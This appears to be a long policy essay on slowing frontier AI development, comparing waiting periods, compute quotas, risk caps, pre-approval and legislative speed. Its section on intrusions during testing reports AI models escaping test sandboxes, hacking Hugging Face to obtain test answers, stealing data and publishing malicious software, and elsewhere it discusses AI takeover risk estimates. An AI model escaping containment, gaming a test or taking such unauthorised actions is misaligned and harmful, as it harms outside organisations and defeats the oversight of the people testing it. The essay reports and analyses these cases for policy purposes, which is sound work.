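Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

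Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe this.

### How much time a waiting period buys

A 60-day wait for each new generation of models delays progress by more than 60 days. But the total delay is shorter than the sum of the waits, because researchers keep working during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

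Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the net effect with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. He assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. A wait of 60 to 90 days delayed AI that could fully automate AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by a median of about three and a half to five months. The range of plausible outcomes around these medians is wide. A 14-day wait delayed the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

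*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) instead examines the arrival of superintelligence, and finds that a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. These results are close to Lifland's, but they come from the same group's model, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the model is right.

By either calculation, Amodei's proposal falls well short of his goal. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The agency would have to extend the wait far beyond 90 days to gain that much time.

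Postponing a training run achieves even less. Amodei described Anthropic's six-week delay as very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the rest of the company's research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both may be right, because a six-week delay can put a company behind its competitors while hardly changing when dangerous capabilities arrive.

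Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much less patient. He compares the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver should stop. He first took Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50, but revised this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. Even if six more generations of models separated self-improvement from a decisive level of capability, as Häggström optimistically supposes, the waits would total only 84 days.

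### Four ways to ration progress

In August, the AI Futures Project set out stronger measures in *How to pace the US frontier*. The group presents four options and recommends starting with the simplest and moving towards those that work better but are harder to run.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to devote all their computing power to running existing models for customers. The companies would keep earning money but could not train anything new. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready, and thinks the US government could impose it with almost no preparation.

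The next option would require a company to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from other research, because many projects are both, so the company would have to publish the results and most of the code from its safety quota. A company that used the quota to improve its products would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The group still assumes that some of this work would improve capabilities, by about as much as another 5% of computing power would.

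An alternative to quotas is for companies to wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. This is a longer version of Amodei's wait. Companies would probably release the model to the public during that time, so people outside the labs would get to know it before researchers used it to build its successors.

The last option is a cap on risk. Independent assessors inside each company would estimate the chance that its activities would lead to a catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below the cap. The group likes this option best in principle, because it rewards companies for making AI safer as well as for slowing down. In the group's example, the assessors expect 18 months at full speed between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. They put the chance of an irreversible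 AI takeover during this period at 75%. The cap would cut this to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. For three companies, that works out to roughly 1% each per month.

The monthly figure is easy to misread because the risk accumulates. If three companies each run a 1% risk per month for 18 months, the total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. If the slowdown extended that period to 30 months, the total would rise to about 60%. Lawmakers who adopted such a ceiling would have to lower it for longer periods, or they would authorise much more risk than they intended. The group itself calls the threshold enormously high, noting that the FAA allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

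In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find that quotas on computing power slow research at once, while a deployment lag such as the nine-month rule has more lasting and structural effects. They would ideally combine the two. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% limit on computing power for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration as AI improves AI) by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent a takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

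According to the AI Futures Project, a slowdown in the United States alone can gain at most about a year of extra time, because China would catch up by then. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about China catching up, since the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI. An international agreement could gain years, perhaps decades. The AI Futures Project describes one in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which governments agree to slow down together, AI research becomes public, and engineers refit data centres to run models but not train them.

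### Who may end the wait

California lawmakers are now considering a combined rule, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December. From April 2027 it would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers spend on frontier research, and make them wait before using a new model for that research (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). The bill leaves both numbers blank. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of its sponsors, think it might gain a year, "quite optimistically". They also see a large loophole, because the limits cover only models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and a newly trained smaller model may already be better at research than a larger one several months old.

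The proposals differ in who has to act before development can resume:

| Proposal | Time it buys | Who can end the wait | Public decision needed to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 ban on superintelligence | No fixed limit | Nobody specified | Yes, "strong public buy-in", by no stated method |
| Amodei's 60–90 days | About two to five months | It expires unless an agency extends it | No |
| Anthropic's 14 days | About two to five weeks | Anthropic | No |
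| Temporary pause | At most about a year if the US acts alone | The federal government | No |
| 70% and 25% quotas | At most about a year if the US acts alone | The government, by changing the quotas | No |
| Nine-month rule | At most about a year if the US acts alone | It expires for each model after nine months | No |
| Ceiling on risk | Depends on the assessed risk | Assessors, under a limit the government sets | No |
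| California bill | Perhaps a year | It expires for each model; the research limit stays until the law changes | No |

Only the 2025 statement requires a public decision before development can continue. Its ban on superintelligence would stay in place if nobody acted, whereas Amodei's waiting period would end.

A law that imposes a 90-day waiting period would still be a public decision, because the legislature would be authorising developers to proceed after the wait unless an agency objected, much as it delegates the approval of aircraft. A standing agency could finish a two-month review in that time, but Congress could not pass a statute in response to the findings if passing one takes years.

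Elected representatives could have a larger part. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a design in which a legislature sets the minimum wait, starting at ten days and possibly rising to 90. In an emergency, an auditor can let a company use a particular model early, for instance to counter another model that is already causing damage. The legislature or a standards body then has to confirm or revoke the exception. But the legislature would not have to decide whether the public wants what the model can do.

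A statute could ban AI development until the legislature votes to lift the ban. This would come closest to ensuring that AI advances no faster than the public can decide on it. But it would also let a determined minority prolong the ban by blocking the vote, even if most people wanted development to proceed.

### Whether anyone would use the time

One objection to a slowdown is that governments and companies would waste it. Amodei held a version of this view in 2023, when campaigners proposed a pause. He thought a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little about dangerous AI by studying them. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong and how to prevent it.

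He explains what engineers would do with the time, but on the public's use of it he writes only that society must have a say and that more time for deliberation "is surely a good thing". Congress could easily be in recess for the whole of a 90-day wait. Wolfe's demand for information would help, and so would the nine-month rule, since voters can judge a model better once they have used it. But the waiting rules do not require a hearing, a consultation or a vote, and without one of these the objection is largely right about the public.

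A wasted pause might even leave society worse prepared. Human researchers would keep finding cheaper ways to run AI, and companies could stockpile training data, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. Under a long international agreement, computing power that nobody was using for research would also accumulate. If the agreement then collapsed, progress could be extremely fast. A longer slowdown therefore makes it more important to settle what happens when it ends.

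### Whether a slowdown protects the leading companies

Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for advocating rules on AI. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that slow down together keep their relative positions, and he writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to limit competition, and Amodei admits that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

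The California bill would limit only developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. Start-ups could use the leaders' newest models for their own AI research without waiting. Lifland and colleagues consider this a flaw because the results might reach the leaders, but it also gives smaller competitors a chance to catch up. According to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants to leave states free to pass stricter laws and to keep developers liable for harm even when they have complied with the new rules. A company that wanted protection from competition and lawsuits would normally ask for rules that bind its smaller rivals too and limit its own liability.

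The danger of capture is greater under a ceiling on risk. Companies would press assessors to report low risk estimates, and a government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project raises both problems and considers computing quotas safer in this respect because they apply equally to all frontier companies and make cheating easier to prove.

### Whether runaway progress is likely

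Much of the case for slowing AI depends on a forecast that AI research will soon accelerate out of control. If the forecast is wrong, a slowdown would delay AI's benefits to prevent an acceleration that was not about to happen.

Some of the best-known evidence for the forecast is indirect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. This does not mean that models improve eight times as fast, since research also depends on computing power and good ideas. Anthropic also writes that full self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

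Forecasts have also changed quickly. In August, members of the AI Futures Project gave median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering. By December, Lifland and colleagues put their medians for automated AI research, a more demanding milestone, in 2027, with the earliest in May. If they are right, the California bill may take effect too late. But estimates that change this much in four months are also an unreliable basis for a law with fixed dates.

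The AI Futures Project has a good defence of the nine-month rule. The rule slows progress most if AI is rapidly speeding up AI research. If AI contributes little, forcing researchers to use an older model hardly hinders them, so a sceptic can accept the rule as a precaution. This defence does not work for a pause or a strict limit on computing power, which would hold back research even if the feared acceleration never came, so those measures need much stronger evidence of danger.

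The democratic argument for waiting applies to steady progress as well as runaway progress, because either can produce a system that nobody can withdraw. If the public needs three years to decide about a capability that arrives in two, the capability will come too soon.

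## The case against requiring approval in advance

Opponents of approval in advance think no law should require the public to approve an AI capability before anyone may use it. Without such a law, capabilities would not pile up awaiting approval. Anyone could build, sell and use AI systems, and the state would step in when somebody caused harm.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, calls letting innovators proceed without prior approval "permissionless innovation". In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he says its opposite is the precautionary principle, a "mother, may I" system in which innovators must ask first. Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that America's philosophy is "try-first" and Europe's is "regulate-first". He credits Congress with America's lead in computing because it let digital technology be "born free" in the 1990s. That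 is only one case, and the United States also had plenty of capital, strong universities and a huge domestic market.

Permissionless innovation puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, an early application of the idea to AI, argues that development should proceed unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. Firms could then use the contract assistant from the first day, and a tenants' group that wanted to restrict it would have to make that case, whereas under approval in advance the developer would have to show that it was safe.

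### What a regulator can know before release

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026), Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute doubts that officials could judge a model's safety. He points out that trials can measure a drug's dangers because its chemistry is fixed, whereas a language model responds to a nearly infinite range of inputs, and even its developers cannot predict or eliminate its false statements. He concludes that a government certificate would give at most a false sense of security. Neil Chilson, a former technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, similarly argues in an article on the website of the advocacy group Encode that laboratory tests can reveal only so much about a general-purpose technology that people will use in many different settings.

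This is a good argument against certifying a model as safe in general, but a weaker one against the proposals of Amodei and others, which would test only for a few named dangers. Testers who watch a model break into a well-defended network have learned something definite, even though they can't list everything else it might do. They learn much less if the model fails to break in.

Requiring approval before release might also leave the public less informed. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told reporters that many of the most worrying risks come from how AI companies use their models internally. Barring a release would not reduce those risks, and independent experts would have to wait longer to examine the model. She prefers to give officials early access and an advisory role, but no veto.

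Review also costs money. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) contrasts AI development cycles, often measured in months, with the five to nine years that the FAA takes to review a new aircraft. None of the main AI proposals would require a wait anywhere near that long, but even short delays are expensive. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), notes that AI companies recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. He overstates the loss if every competitor has to wait equally long, because each model's profitable period would start later but need not be shorter.

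Most uses of AI also harm nobody. Suppose that 1,000 firms want to use the contract assistant and ten of them would harm somebody with it. An approval body would have to examine all 1,000, delaying the 990 harmless ones, and might still miss some of the ten. A court would hear only the cases in which something went wrong. Avoiding so much work and delay is a good reason to skip the review if a payment can make up for the harm, but not if one of the ten firms could cause a disaster.

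Critics also fear how officials would use the power to block models. Thierer suggests that government control over releases could violate the First Amendment's ban on prior restraint, which means requiring official permission to publish. The Center for Data Innovation notes that a much narrower rule, which requires former national security officials to submit their books for review, has led to years of disputes over delays and censorship.

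### Early rules that outlast their reasons

Legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, think lawmakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Their main example is the use of computing power to decide which models a law covers. Legislators in California and New York chose thresholds meant to cover only the largest models, but many more models have crossed them or soon will. The thresholds can also miss dangerous models, the loophole Lifland and colleagues found in California's new bill.

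Once a rule takes effect, companies reorganise around it, and the people who handle compliance have a reason to keep it. A rule can also spread beyond the place that adopted it. California's flammability standard for furniture became in effect a national one, and manufacturers met it with flame retardants whose harm to health became clear only later. Dickinson and Frazier compare writing durable, technology-specific AI laws to "pouring wet cement during an earthquake".

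They suggest three ways to make a statute easier to correct. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. A sunrise clause delays enforcement until, for example, an agency has the experts to do the work. Retrospective review requires the government to check whether the law reduced the harm it targeted. But they doubt that legislators will use these tools much, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision.

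Lawmakers sometimes correct an early mistake. Thierer presents Colorado's 2024 AI law as a warning, but the state's legislature voted in 2025 to postpone it because of its costs and confusing provisions. The law had not yet taken effect, which probably made it easier to change.

### The value of waiting

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, uses the finance concept of a real option to explain why a government might leave the pacing problem alone for a while. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A company that waits may learn whether the investment is worth making. Rinehart argues that regulators also hold such an option, and that they use it up if they pass a rule that is hard to repeal.

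This invented example shows when it is better to wait before making a rule. Suppose a new capability is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. If it is harmful, a rule against it brings society a benefit of 100. If it is harmless, the rule causes a permanent loss of 80. A year of use will show which it is. Let *h* be the harm done during that year if the capability is harmful.

- **Acting now** is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 80 = 10.
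- **Waiting a year** is worth ½ × (100 − *h*) + ½ × 0 = 50 − *h*/2, because the legislature passes the rule only if the capability proves harmful.

Waiting is better if 50 − *h*/2 is more than 10, so *h* must be below 80. If the harm during the year is 20, waiting is worth 40, four times as much as acting at once. If the harm is 90, waiting is worth only 5, so the legislature should act now.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions. If the legislature learns nothing during the year, waiting gains nothing, because the legislature faces the same gamble later and the harm has already occurred. And if a sunset clause cuts the loss caused by a mistaken rule from 80 to 10, acting now is worth 45, and waiting is better only if *h* is below 10. Sunset clauses of the kind Dickinson and Frazier recommend would therefore remove most of the reason to wait.

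The same reasoning can justify delaying a release. Suppose the developer cannot recall the model, perhaps because anyone can download it and keep a copy. The model brings benefits of 80 if it is harmless and does damage of 100 if it is harmful. Releasing it now is worth ½ × 80 − ½ × 100 = −10. If a year of testing would show whether the model is harmful, the developer could wait and release it only if it is harmless. Even if the delay halved the benefits, waiting would be worth ½ × 40 = 20. Rinehart supports his argument with a remark by the economists Bronwyn Hall and Beethika Khan that the real choice is between adopting now and deferring. They were writing about adopting new technology, so their remark applies to a release at least as naturally as to a law.

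The case against advance approval therefore depends on whether the release or the rule is harder to undo. A company that runs a model on its own computers can usually withdraw it, at least before customers depend on it. In June 2026, Anthropic took Fable 5 offline and restored it after 18 days, according to Tom's Hardware. Once a company publishes a model's weights for download, it permanently loses control of them.

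Rinehart replies to people worried about existential risks that "detection is more important than prevention". That holds only if somebody can still stop the danger after detecting it. A government that waits also needs some way to learn. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend that governments immediately develop this ability through reporting duties and powers to gather information, while avoiding significant barriers to innovation. Their plan fits the logic of the real option better than doing nothing, because governments would learn more from a year of waiting.

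### Existing law and the exceptions its defenders allow

Much existing law would apply to AI even without a new statute. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and also cites consumer protection and the power to recall products. Dickinson and Frazier put more weight on the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. If a company keeps publishing statements about someone that it knows its chatbot invented, that person can sue for defamation. If an autonomous machine injures somebody, a court can ask whether its design was defective or its operator was careless.

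Dickinson and Frazier see several advantages in relying on courts. Judges can apply a standard such as "reasonable care" to a machine that no legislator imagined. Lawsuits bring facts about failures into the open, and the people who bring them are seeking compensation for real losses, not carrying out a president's wishes. Dickinson and Frazier concede that courts can be slow, but they prefer delay to locking in a mistake. They are probably right about the contract assistant, because a legislature would learn more from a few cases about unlawful leases than from a hearing held before anyone had signed one.

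The same writers make exceptions for the most powerful models. Thierer would let CAISI oversee the safety and security of frontier models and would accept giving it more authority and money. Dickinson and Frazier allow narrow, temporary statutes for new systemic risks. Their positions on frontier models are close to OpenAI's plan for an evaluator without a veto.

Events in 2026 also showed that a government without a formal approval system may improvise one. President Trump stated in his executive order of 2 June that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, according to the Center for American Progress. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Fable 5 offline. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball calls the result involuntary pre-approval and adds that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American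 companies at the government's request.

Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute considers this worse than a drug-style regulator, which he also opposes. Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that a regulator created by Congress would have to publish its reasons and hear appeals. Anthropic instead had to negotiate privately over evidence the government had presented only verbally. He wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and limits what officials may do. If officials will block models anyway when they are frightened enough, refusing to create an approval process does not guarantee that companies can release models without approval.

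### Slow adoption as a brake

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a different reason to doubt that public decisions must keep up with capabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a new capability changes little by itself. Developers first have to turn it into a useful product, then people and organisations have to change how they work, and each stage takes time. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners redesigned buildings and production around it.

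Institutions are especially cautious where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that looked good in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in practice. After such failures, hospitals want evidence from their own wards before they trust the next tool. Banks might likewise refuse to lend against leases signed by AI systems until courts had upheld some. Such caution partly substitutes for an approval body, since it limits how many people a faulty system can affect while others learn about it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades, and they want governments to make society more resilient to failures instead of restricting who may build powerful models.

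In a guide published in September 2025, they clarified that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. That November, they wrote a joint essay with members of the AI Futures Project, who expect much faster change. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong artificial general intelligence arrived, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. The argument for relying on slow adoption therefore has a limit, which its proponents accept.

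Slow adoption is partly a product of regulation. Hospitals are careful because regulators check medical devices and patients can sue, so removing approval requirements would weaken the caution that is supposed to replace them. Buyers also mainly protect themselves. A landlord may thoroughly test whether an AI assistant saves money without checking whether the leases it writes are fair to tenants. Some harms do not depend on adoption, since an AI agent that can break into computers can attack companies that never chose to use it.

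### The intrusions during testing

The attack that alarmed Amodei began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reports that they took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed. They entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and the company shut them out two days later, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI took ten days from the break-in to tell Hugging Face that its models were responsible.

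Hugging Face found the intrusion within two days, but a public-interest law group did not sue OpenAI until 29 September, 80 days after the break-in (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the suit asks a California court to prevent a repeat, and that OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Any court order will come long after Hugging Face stopped the attack itself.

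Anthropic's incidents took far longer to discover. After OpenAI's disclosure, the company searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. In the most serious case, a model obtained passwords and several hundred rows of a company's data. Another model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour.

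Anthropic found all three intrusions on 24 July, though the earliest dated from April. Three days later it told the two organisations it could reach, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August the company discovered a further set of connected tests, which contained a fourth intrusion that had gone unnoticed since January.

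Anthropic acted quickly and voluntarily once it knew. It stopped its cyber tests on the first day of the review. By the end of August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and had asked outside testers to adopt stricter practices.

These cases are a strong argument against relying on lawsuits alone. A company can't sue if it doesn't know an AI model has broken into its systems, and the best evidence is in the developer's own records. Anthropic searched its records only because the victim in OpenAI's case had noticed and gone public. Legally requiring developers to keep and search these records, and to report what they find, would make accountability afterwards much stronger without making anyone wait for permission.

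The law is also uncertain. Dickinson and Frazier expect courts to apply familiar principles to AI. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the group suing OpenAI says the company "straightforwardly violated California law". But Anthropic warns that liability for autonomous AI is still an open question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

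Approval before release would not have prevented these intrusions either, because they happened during tests of the kind that an approval body would require. Rules for safe testing, or examiners inside the companies, would have been more likely to prevent them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests that an examiner at OpenAI could have found warning signs beforehand.

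### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

The attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

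An earlier private suit shows the delays more clearly. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents then found his conversations with ChatGPT and sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of September, about five and a half months after he died and one month after the suit. Florida sued 14 months after his death, and the eight states sued after 18 months.

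Dickinson and Frazier could fairly point out that the Raine suit made private conversations public, and that the product changed within weeks, much faster than most legislatures act. But neither the new controls nor any damages could undo the death. An approval body might also have missed the danger. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a problem that a brief test before release would not have revealed.

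Most of the federal plans for frontier models concentrate on catastrophes, so they would not have required anyone to examine a chatbot's effect on a troubled teenager. The courts may remain the main control on that kind of harm even if Congress passes one of those plans. A judgment against OpenAI would bind only that company, but it would give other developers a strong reason to change their products. OpenAI says it wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry, which would require legislation.

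## How fast legislatures act and how fast AI capabilities grow

The European Union took 39 months to bring its AI Act into force but only eight to amend it. Most AI bills in the US Congress never come to a vote. Estimates of how fast AI capabilities grow also vary widely, so how far the law falls behind depends on which law and which capability one compares.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The main stages after that were:

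- **December 2022.** EU governments agreed on their common position, within a week of ChatGPT's release.
- **June 2023.** The European Parliament adopted a version with duties for developers of general-purpose models, which the Commission had not foreseen.
- **December 2023.** Negotiators for the governments and Parliament struck a deal.
- **August 2024.** The Act entered into force.
- **February 2025.** Its bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, took effect.
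- **August 2025.** The duties for general-purpose models took effect, 32 months after ChatGPT came out.

The heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data and assess each system before selling it. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* reports that Parliament voted 569 to 45 to postpone them until December 2027 for most high-risk systems and until August 2028 for those in products that EU safety law already covers. The stated purpose was to leave time for guidance and technical standards.

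The first high-risk duties will start 79 months after the Commission proposed them. Slightly more than half of that comes after the Act entered into force, so a faster vote would have removed less than half of the delay.

### Why some laws passed quickly

The Digital Omnibus, the law that postponed the high-risk duties, passed much faster than the Act. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original deadline was six days later. If the institutions had missed it, companies would have had to meet the duties without the standards that explain how, so all sides had a reason to settle.

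Members of Parliament used the same law to ban "nudification" apps, which make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, which did not then include it. A separate ban would have needed its own proposal and time on the legislative schedule.

Congress also acted quickly on this subject. The Take It Down Act, which Legisletter calls the first federal law of the AI era, makes it a crime to post intimate images without consent, including AI deepfakes. It became law in May 2025, four months after its sponsors reintroduced it, though platforms had another year to set up a removal procedure. It helped that legislators could describe the forbidden act in a sentence and that hardly anyone wanted to defend it.

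State laws on frontier models are a harder test of legislative speed, because they regulate rich companies. The sponsor of California's SB 53, one of the transparency laws that Anthropic backed, introduced it in January 2025. Governor Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to eTrade for all. New York's similar RAISE Act was introduced in March 2025 and signed in December, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since added SB 315.

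However, SB 53 followed an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) attributes the veto to intense lobbying by technology companies. Newsom said he objected because the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He then commissioned a report from experts, and SB 53 adopted its emphasis on disclosure. California needed 23 months, counting from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024.

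Later states could copy earlier laws. New York's governor brought the RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53 before signing it. The ACLU (2026) analysed 1,804 state and federal bills with Brown University and found that legislators often borrow and refine one another's wording. A developer that already complies in California also has less reason to fight the same duties elsewhere. All these laws require disclosure, which is much easier to agree on than a rule that makes companies wait for permission.

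### Bills that never reach a decision

Counting only the laws that passed makes legislatures look faster than they are, because it leaves out the bills that failed. *Position: Bridge the Gaps between AI Development and Regulation*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, found that only 4.23% of US AI bills introduced from 2017 to 2025 reached any terminal outcome.

An earlier poster, *From Proposals to Enactment* by Mansur Ali Khan, Rushdi and Akengin, explains the method and reports the same 4.23%. The researchers collected 150 federal bills from Congress's website and sorted them by how far each had got. A terminal outcome means that Congress either passed the bill or declined it. Bills that expired at the end of a Congress do not count, although they also failed to become law. Congress passed three of the 150 bills and declined one, while 89 stalled in committee. None of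 the three that passed concerned AI safety. Four bills out of 150 is 2.7%, and the poster does not explain why this differs from 4.23%.

On either figure, Congress almost never decides on AI bills, but it decides on bills in general about as rarely. The poster gives a rate of 6.25% for all bills. Among 150 bills, the difference between that and the 4.23% rate for AI bills is about three bills, which could easily be chance.

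The researchers also tested 12 features to see which predicted stalling. Bills with more sponsors stalled more often, and this was the only result that met the usual 5% standard of significance. The researchers suggest that broad coalitions prolong debate, but the result may be a fluke. Even if none of the features had an effect, 12 independent tests would produce at least one significant result nearly half the time.

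Counting bills also makes Congress look less productive than it is. Many bills duplicate one another, and leaders often fold a proposal into a larger bill that has to pass. The National AI Initiative Act, for example, became law as part of the defence bill for 2021, while the separate House bill did not pass.

States enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate, according to *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, a study of 1,419 state bills by Mansur Ali Khan, Akengin and colleagues. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, and support from both parties mattered most for enactment. Virginia Commonwealth University counted nearly 900 state bills from 2019 to 2024, of which 142, or about 16%, passed.

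Many of these laws are minor, however. Brookings' *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* found that legislatures passed 38.6% of bills on responsible governance but only 15.5% of bills on transparency and trust. Brookings suspects that the governance bills are mostly uncontroversial proposals to set up institutions. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) reports that states enacted 219 AI bills in 2025, but stresses that most AI bills either are not substantive regulation or apply only to particular sectors.

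Bills usually fail without being voted down. *AI Watermarking* (2026) covers 43 pieces of American and European legislation on labelling AI-generated content. Seven became law, and most of the bills that failed died automatically when a legislative session ended. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) follows a North Carolina bill that two committees approved within eight days in the spring of 2025. It then went to a third committee, on election law, and is still there, though nobody has voted against it.

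### Delay after a law has passed

Even a law with broad support can take years to have any effect. In March 2022, Congress required operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, to report serious cyberattacks to the government within 72 hours. The duty would apply only once the federal cybersecurity agency had written detailed rules. Congress gave the agency two years to propose the rules and another 18 months to finish them.

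The agency published its proposal, which covered roughly 300,000 organisations, in April 2024, close to the deadline. Many of those organisations had objections. The agency then missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rules, which explains the missing definition that Fatima Khan noted. Congress had decided that companies must report serious attacks, but the agency still had to decide which attacks were serious enough to count and which companies were important enough to report them. An AI law would raise similar questions about which incidents and models it covers.

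### New models and longer tasks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 two and a half months later. It previewed Mythos in April 2026, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, had Opus 5.5 ready by September and released Fable 5.2 in November. These major models came slightly less than two and a half months apart on average. OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex in February to GPT-6.2 Astra in November, with at least four numbered models in between, an average of less than two months apart.

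Release dates do not show how much better each model is. The most widely used measure of that comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays experienced professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and finds its 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of GPT-5, from August 2025, at about two hours and 17 minutes. The model usually finishes tasks several times faster than a human does.

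*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly forecasts became outdated. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon of any AI model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, more than double its predecessor's five.

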